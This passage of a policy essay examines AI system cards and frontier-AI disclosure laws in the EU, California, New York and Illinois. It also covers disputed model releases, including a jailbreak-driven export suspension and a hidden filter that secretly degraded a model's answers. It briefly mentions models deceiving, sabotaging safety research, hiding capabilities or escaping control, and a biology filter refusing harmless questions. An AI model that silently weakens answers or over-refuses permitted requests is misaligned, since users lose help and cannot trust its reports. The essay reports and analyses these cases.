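The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how a developer can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have to show their compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

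Under that chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a *model report* by the time it puts a model on the European market, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report. In the report, the developer must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and say whether anyone outside the company contributed to the decision. Published system cards mostly lack this information.

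The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. A signatory publishes a summary of the model report only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The AI Office may therefore know how a company reached a release decision when readers of the system card can only guess.

The Code also comes closer than the state laws to imposing a duty not to release an unsafe model. Signatories commit to proceed only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. But each signatory defines "acceptable" in its own framework and then judges whether its model meets that standard.

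The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before launching a model, and the AI Office may receive the model report only on launch day. The Commission is therefore much better placed to reverse a release than to prevent one.

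### California: summaries for the public

California's law gives the public more information but the regulator less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new or substantially modified model no later than the day they deploy it.

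The report has to summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. The law encourages developers to disclose more but does not require them to, so a few pages could be enough.

SB 53 makes it harder for developers to reuse some of their past reasons for late or missing system cards. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, but under the law a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could still claim that a preview exists mainly for evaluation, but this would be hard to argue for a model that anyone can use in an app. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but the law defines frontier models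 by the computing power used to train them.

For models that only staff use, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

SB 53 legally requires a developer to follow its published framework, but the developer can change that framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one. A developer could also keep its legally required framework modest and put more ambitious commitments in a separate policy that it calls voluntary.

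The law also covers only part of what a system card covers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update would not meet this definition. A cyberattack by a human hacker who uses a model as a tool and supervises it throughout apparently would not either, although that kind of misuse was much of the reason for restricting Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

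Only California's Attorney General can sue for a violation of SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law provides for court orders to protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangers, but not for court orders to stop an unsafe release.

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators responded to opposition by removing that requirement and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

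### New York: a release ban that lawmakers removed

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes. California's law has no such prohibition. According to the National Law Review, critical harm included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people.

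Supporters of the prohibition argued that publication was not enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) said the New York bill would provide recourse against companies that failed to protect the public. Under SB 53, a company can comply by following its own framework, even if that framework is weak.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected in her memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

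Her objection has some merit, because "unreasonable risk" would have left a developer to guess how a court would later judge its safety tests, when experts disagree about what those tests show. But lawmakers could have made the prohibition more specific, for example by tying it to particular test results or safeguards. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead repeals the 2025 text and replaces it with duties very close to California's.

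RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027 and differs from SB 53 in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules and add reporting requirements.

RAISE prohibits a large developer from deploying a model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and includes nothing about the model's safety. A company that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

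### Illinois: an annual audit

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the audits that California had dropped. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the laws in the other two states. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, and the duties on frameworks and audits take effect later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

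From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

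Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the findings. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear, for example, whether the joint business group that Anthropic runs with Accenture would disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

The auditor checks whether a developer has followed the rules, including the developer's own framework, but does not decide whether a model is safe. An audit could still reveal a lot about release decisions. If a framework requires a committee to review the safeguards before a launch, the auditor can look for evidence that it did. But the audit is annual, so the auditor may not discover a missed review until months after the launch.

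The table compares the four laws. The entries for the EU include what signatories of the Code have agreed to do.

| Law | What the developer must write | Who sees it | Deadline | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documentation, framework, model report | AI Office; a summary for the public in some cases | Model report by market launch, with a possible short extension | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
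| California SB 53 | Framework, report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use | The public; the state alone for internal use | Model report by deployment; internal use normally every three months | None on safety grounds |
| New York RAISE, from January 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | The public; a state office for internal use | Model report by deployment; disclosure statement beforehand | Daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement; none on safety grounds |
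| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 (frameworks and audits from 2028) | As in New York, plus an auditor's report | The public, with redactions; state officials for internal use | Model report by deployment; audit report within 30 days of receipt | As in New York |

### The accusation against OpenAI

By December 2026, only the EU and California had rules in force that a regulator could have applied to a release. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

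The accusation concerned a developer's duty to follow its own framework. OpenAI published the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) on 5 February, the day it released the model, and treated the model as having reached its "High" level in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models at that level, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch.

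OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune reported that the company pointed to the safety report published with the model, where it had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with the release because both were public, which is a good argument for requiring publication. But OpenAI used the launch document to explain what its framework meant. If a developer can interpret an ambiguity in its own favour on launch day, the duty to follow the framework becomes much weaker. If the explanation materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and justify the change within 30 days.

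SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable. That exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework, so even if OpenAI believed its own reading of the framework, that might not be a complete defence. A court would have to decide what the framework required. The Midas Project can't bring that case, and its accusation does not show that OpenAI broke the law or that the Attorney General took the matter up.

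The European Commission can ask a company for documents without announcing it, so outsiders might not learn of the early stages of an investigation. By December, it had also had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. A lack of public fines at that point would be weak evidence of how strictly it intends to enforce the rules.

Regulators can also use older laws, as Florida's attorney general was trying to do in the court case against OpenAI. In June the federal government had already used an older law to quickly take a model off the market.

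### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered it to obtain an export licence for both. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. It applied to any foreign person anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic.

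Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, although the order did not directly forbid Americans to use them. The company reportedly could not check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Its older models remained available.

According to Anthropic's account, summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position.

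Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records that the Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners, then ended all the restrictions on 30 June. The suspension had lasted 18 days. The department wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

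There is no good evidence that the published system card played any part in the suspension. Officials could have read it, and Anthropic had disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. But the reported concern was about a particular way around the safeguards, which officials could have learned about from a tester, a user or their own work. Anthropic corrected the card on 25 June, during the suspension, but the correction concerned the misalignment risk rating, not jailbreaks.

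Export controls let the government act quickly. If a jailbreak really had made dangerous hacking available to anyone, a three-day response would have been much better than waiting for an annual audit. But export controls are a crude way to deal with a faulty safeguard. They restrict users by nationality, although an American can use a jailbreak as easily as anyone else. In this case, they led Anthropic to cut off customers who were doing nothing dangerous. Without a published standard, other developers could not tell how serious a jailbreak had to be for the government to intervene.

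Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". None of the three state laws creates such a process. The EU's procedure is closer, since Article 93 lists the measures the Commission can request and the AI Office may first discuss the problem with the developer.

### Have legal duties made the cards longer?

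Anthropic was publishing very long cards before these laws applied. Its card for Claude Opus 4 came out three months before the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect and four months before California's governor signed SB 53.

The length of Anthropic's later cards doesn't follow the legal timetable either. Most of the growth between April and June 2026 was outside the chapter on safety-framework thresholds, the one closest to what SB 53 requires. The September card was shorter, although the Commission had gained its enforcement powers a month earlier.

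Google is a more plausible case of a company responding to the law. Its safety reports became much longer between November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and September 2026. But the later report also described a more capable model, and Google's competitors had published much longer documents in the meantime. A statement from Google that it had added a passage to comply with a particular law would be much stronger evidence than the timing.

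OpenAI's statement about the extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex is a small example of text that helps with compliance. It clarified a framework that OpenAI was legally required to follow, although OpenAI may have wanted to clear up the ambiguity anyway. Such clarifications add little to a card's length.

The laws could make cards shorter. A developer that has to give the AI Office a full model report might publish less of it. All three state laws also penalise misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a cautious lawyer may prefer one vague sentence to a page of specific claims that someone could challenge. But a developer that expects an annual audit has a reason to record its tests and decisions more carefully, though most of that record could stay inside the company.

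## Does publishing, and publishing at length, change what developers do?

Publishing could affect a developer through legal penalties for misleading statements, but Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed cards before those penalties existed. It could also work in other ways, each of which would leave different evidence: staff might run a test because outsiders will look for the result, fix a fault to avoid criticism, keep a promise because somebody could quote it, or try to match a rival's published score.

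### How publishing could affect a developer

If the prospect of publishing leads to more testing, developers would test models with system cards more thoroughly than equally capable models without them. This is hard to check, because developers tend to skip the card for models they consider less important, and they might have tested those models less anyway. Internal messages could settle whether publishing affected the testing, but they rarely become public.

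Fear of criticism could lead a developer to fix a fault between drafting a card and publishing it, or to avoid running a test that could embarrass it. If avoidance were common, developers would drop tests from their cards after bad results and not replace them. But developers also drop tests that have become too easy for their models, so an outsider would need to look at the last scores before each test was dropped.

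Critics can quote a published commitment against the developer that made it. The Midas Project did this with OpenAI's framework over GPT-5.3-Codex and got an explanation of the wording, but there is no public sign that the release changed. If this pressure works, developers would sometimes change their release decisions after critics quote them. They may also write vaguer commitments next time, which anyone who only counts breaches would mistake for compliance.

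Legal liability should affect the wording of system cards first. Comparing a developer's cards from before and after January 2026, when California's law took effect, could show whether the developer now gives more evidence for each claim about catastrophic risk or just makes fewer claims.

If developers compare themselves with rivals, a test that one developer reports would later appear in others' cards. Copying would be hard to confirm, though, because the UK AI Security Institute may bring the same test to several companies at once. Comparison could also lower standards, if a developer sees a competitor release a model with a similar fault and suffer no consequences.

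### What length could add or take away

A long card could have benefits and costs that a short one lacks. The table lists what would count as evidence for each, and what might look like evidence but have another cause.

| Possible effect of length | What would be observed | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check the methods | Someone repeats a test or finds an error in it, and the developer corrects the result or a safeguard | The developer had already found the error |
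| Minor failures are on record | Critics cite a failure from an old card when the fault returns, and the developer acts | The fault was well known anyway |
| Important results are hard to find | Readers miss a serious result in a long card but find it in a shorter version | Readers saw the result and thought it unimportant |
| Writing takes staff time | Testers postpone tests or repairs to finish the card | The launch date caused the rush |
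| The card looks rigorous | Readers trust a long card more than a short one with the same evidence | The extra pages contained extra evidence |

Experiments with readers could test the third and fifth effects fairly cheaply. The others depend on what happens inside the company or on rare events after publication.

Long documents also need more correcting. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected the wrong model names on charts in three sections, a description of one chart's results, and a statement of which setting the model had done best at in a business simulation. None of these errors affected a safety conclusion.

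### A safeguard changed within two days

More importantly, the same round of corrections recorded that the developer had replaced the hidden safeguard against frontier AI development, which had angered users. This is the clearest known case of readers changing what a developer did.

Anthropic had described the original safeguard in three paragraphs near the front of the card. The safeguard covered work such as large-scale training systems and AI chip design. Anthropic would let Fable 5 answer these requests but alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or use a lightly retrained version. For hacking and biology, it passed requests to an older model instead. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

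The launch announcement did not mention this safeguard. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), Anthropic listed three areas its filters covered and said it would tell users whenever a request went to the older model. A customer who read only the announcement would have had no reason to suspect a fourth, hidden filter.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the backlash began within hours and centred on the passage in the card. The critics included open-model researchers and AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said the policy strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging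 others who tried to do so.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, focused on the secrecy. On release day he wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". A second, practical objection was that users had helped Anthropic improve earlier filters by reporting harmless requests that were blocked, but couldn't do the same for a hidden filter.

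Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it had hidden the safeguard so that it could launch sooner with few false alarms, because making a visible filter robust to probing takes time. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

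The explanation is plausible, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reasonably asks why, if hiding a filter makes it stronger, Anthropic did not hide the filters for more dangerous subjects such as hacking.

The evidence strongly suggests that the disclosure, not users' experience of the model, caused the change. The safeguard was invisible by design and would have affected very few requests. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Willison (2026) objected by quoting the card, as Lambert had done, and neither presented a weakened answer as evidence. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* instead reports that researchers found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. This doesn't match Anthropic's description of the original safeguard, which did not reroute requests.

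By contrast, users didn't need a system card to notice that Fable 5's biology filter flagged harmless questions. When Understanding AI's writer asked the model "What is protein?", the question went to the older model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by early August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Even in this case, complaints may not have been the main cause, because Anthropic had said at launch that it would make its filters more precise.

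Without the passage in the card, outsiders might never have learned of the hidden safeguard. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that hidden changes like this are very hard to detect, since a developer can apply them to a few users and withdraw them quickly. It also points to a conflict with Anthropic's published principles for Claude, under which the model should make it clear when it isn't helping to the best of its ability. Critics can quote a published commitment like this one when they challenge a developer's conduct.

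The *prospect* of publishing had much less effect. Anthropic launched the safeguard knowing that the card would describe it. The company had also studied how the safeguard affected the model and interviewed Claude models about the policy. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress, but the launch version did not increase them. Neither this research nor the coming disclosure led Anthropic to make the safeguard visible before launch.

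Readers also got only part of what they wanted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic kept the restriction, citing its terms of service and the danger that foreign adversaries would use Claude to improve their chips. Afterwards, Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he could now at least tell when the model was restricting him, but he still wanted unrestricted access for academics and non-profits.

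The case is good evidence that publishing changes what developers do, but weak evidence that publishing at length does. Anthropic could have fitted the three paragraphs into a ten-page card. The card's length didn't stop readers from finding them, but they were near the front and many specialists were reading on the first day. A similar passage deep in the results might have taken longer to find.

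The criticism could also discourage developers from disclosing such safeguards. Anthropic was criticized because it disclosed the safeguard, and a company that had said nothing would probably have escaped criticism. Forethought suggests that developers pledge not to use undisclosed changes of this kind and that they describe disclosed ones prominently.

### Studies of disclosure in other fields

A single case can't show how often publishing changes a developer's behaviour. Researchers have studied disclosure for longer in other fields, sometimes with a comparison group.

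In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Some cities in the county required the display and others left it voluntary. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these differences to study inspection scores and restaurant revenue, and compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those elsewhere in California. Inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

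Later evidence undermines the finding that the grades reduced illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with better data and found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The higher inspection scores are also hard to interpret, because inspectors may have become more generous once a letter in the window depended on their marks.

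A study of drinking water offers stronger evidence that disclosure changes behaviour. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to report violations of safety standards to their customers every year, and the larger ones had to mail the report directly. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The rule led the larger suppliers to reduce their violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Most households cannot switch to another water supplier, so the likely cause was public embarrassment or political pressure rather than lost customers.

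A government inspector grades restaurants and the law defines a water violation, but an AI developer chooses many of the tests in its system card and usually judges for itself whether the results are acceptable. Diners also see a restaurant's grade before they order, while a system card normally appears when the model is already on sale.

The annual reports of American companies are a better comparison for length. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, found that the median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. They used a statistical method to sort the text into 150 topics and found that three accounted for almost all the growth: fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors. New requirements from regulators and accounting bodies explained most of the growth. The reports also became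 more repetitive, less specific and harder to read.

Even professional investors seem to miss information in company reports. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared each company's reports from one year to the next. Companies that changed their wording substantially tended to do worse afterwards, yet their share prices did not react when the reports came out. Betting against those companies and buying shares in the ones that had changed little would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models predict.

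If investors with money at stake overlook changes in a long document, readers of system cards probably do too. But annual reports follow a fixed form and thousands appear every year, so a single one may get little attention, while dozens of specialists may read a leading developer's system card on the day it appears. Regulation also explains less of the growth of system cards than of annual reports.

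Environmental impact statements are closer to what a system card would need to be to inform a release. American law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but lets them approve a harmful project after studying it. In *NEPA: Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (2016), John Ruple and Mark Capone compared companies' initial proposals for oil and gas projects in the Mountain West with the versions the government approved. The approved versions generally had lower predicted environmental impacts.

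This suggests that a duty to study and publish can change a decision without dictating it. But the comparison doesn't include similar projects without statements. Companies may ask for more than they expect to get, and other environmental laws may have forced some of the changes. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged about 660 pages. Long statements can therefore accompany real changes to a project, though shorter ones might have led to the same changes.

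The biggest difference from system cards is timing. Agencies have published drafts of these statements and taken public comments before deciding, and opponents can challenge an inadequate statement in court. An AI developer that published a draft card a month before launch would give readers a similar chance to comment, but might also reveal its plans to competitors.

### The case against mandatory disclosure

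In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring companies to inform consumers rarely work. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and people have to read, understand and use it. Failure at any step defeats the purpose. People also face far more disclosures than they could read, so improving one doesn't help much. Lawmakers keep adding requirements anyway, because disclosure is politically easy and costs the government little.

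*Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (Craswell, 2013) distinguishes disclosures meant to help consumers choose among existing products from those meant to give sellers a reason to improve them. The second kind can succeed even if most consumers never read it, so testing what they understood would be the wrong way to judge it. For example, Massachusetts water suppliers reduced their violations after disclosure even though their customers could not switch suppliers.

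The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 supports Craswell's answer. Very few customers can have read that page of the card, but enough specialists did to make Anthropic act. The criticism still applies to other readers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider were mainly concerned with ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions, and a hospital manager choosing an AI system is in a similar position. Specialists may protect that manager if they happen to care about the same fault, but they may never notice a fault that matters only to hospitals.

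### Shorter and layered reports

A layered report, with a short summary above the details, could serve both groups. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces an online version for benchmark results. It gathers scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and has separate views for researchers and policy readers. Someone who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can trace the score to the advanced part of a particular version of the test.

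Building the site also showed how incomplete the underlying reports are. Of the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half the cases. A short summary can't supply information that nobody recorded, so shorter reports still depend on detailed ones. The format is also built around benchmark scores, which are only part of a release decision.

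Reuel and colleagues refined the site through interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Interviews can show what readers want, but finding out whether a format helps them decide takes an experiment. In medicine, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch (2009) ran randomised trials of a one-page "drug facts box", a table of a drug's benefits and side effects. In one trial, 68% of people who saw the boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual text from drug advertisements.

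Simplifying a document does not always help. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton gave people different versions of a privacy notice before asking them intimate questions. The simpler versions had little or no effect on what people understood or were willing to reveal. The drug box may have worked better because it gave comparable figures for a choice people had to make. System cards rarely provide such figures, because two developers seldom report the same dangerous-capability test under the same conditions.

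A similar experiment with system cards would be simple to run. Researchers could present the same evidence to hospital buyers, officials and safety specialists in a full card, a ten-page summary with appendices, or a list of changes since the previous model. Each version would contain one serious result. The researchers could record which readers found it, how long they took, and whether it changed what they would buy or approve.

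The developer would still decide what goes in the top layer, so any such format needs a rule about what the summary must include. For most customers, the top layer of Anthropic's disclosures about Fable 5 was the launch announcement, which left out the hidden safeguard.
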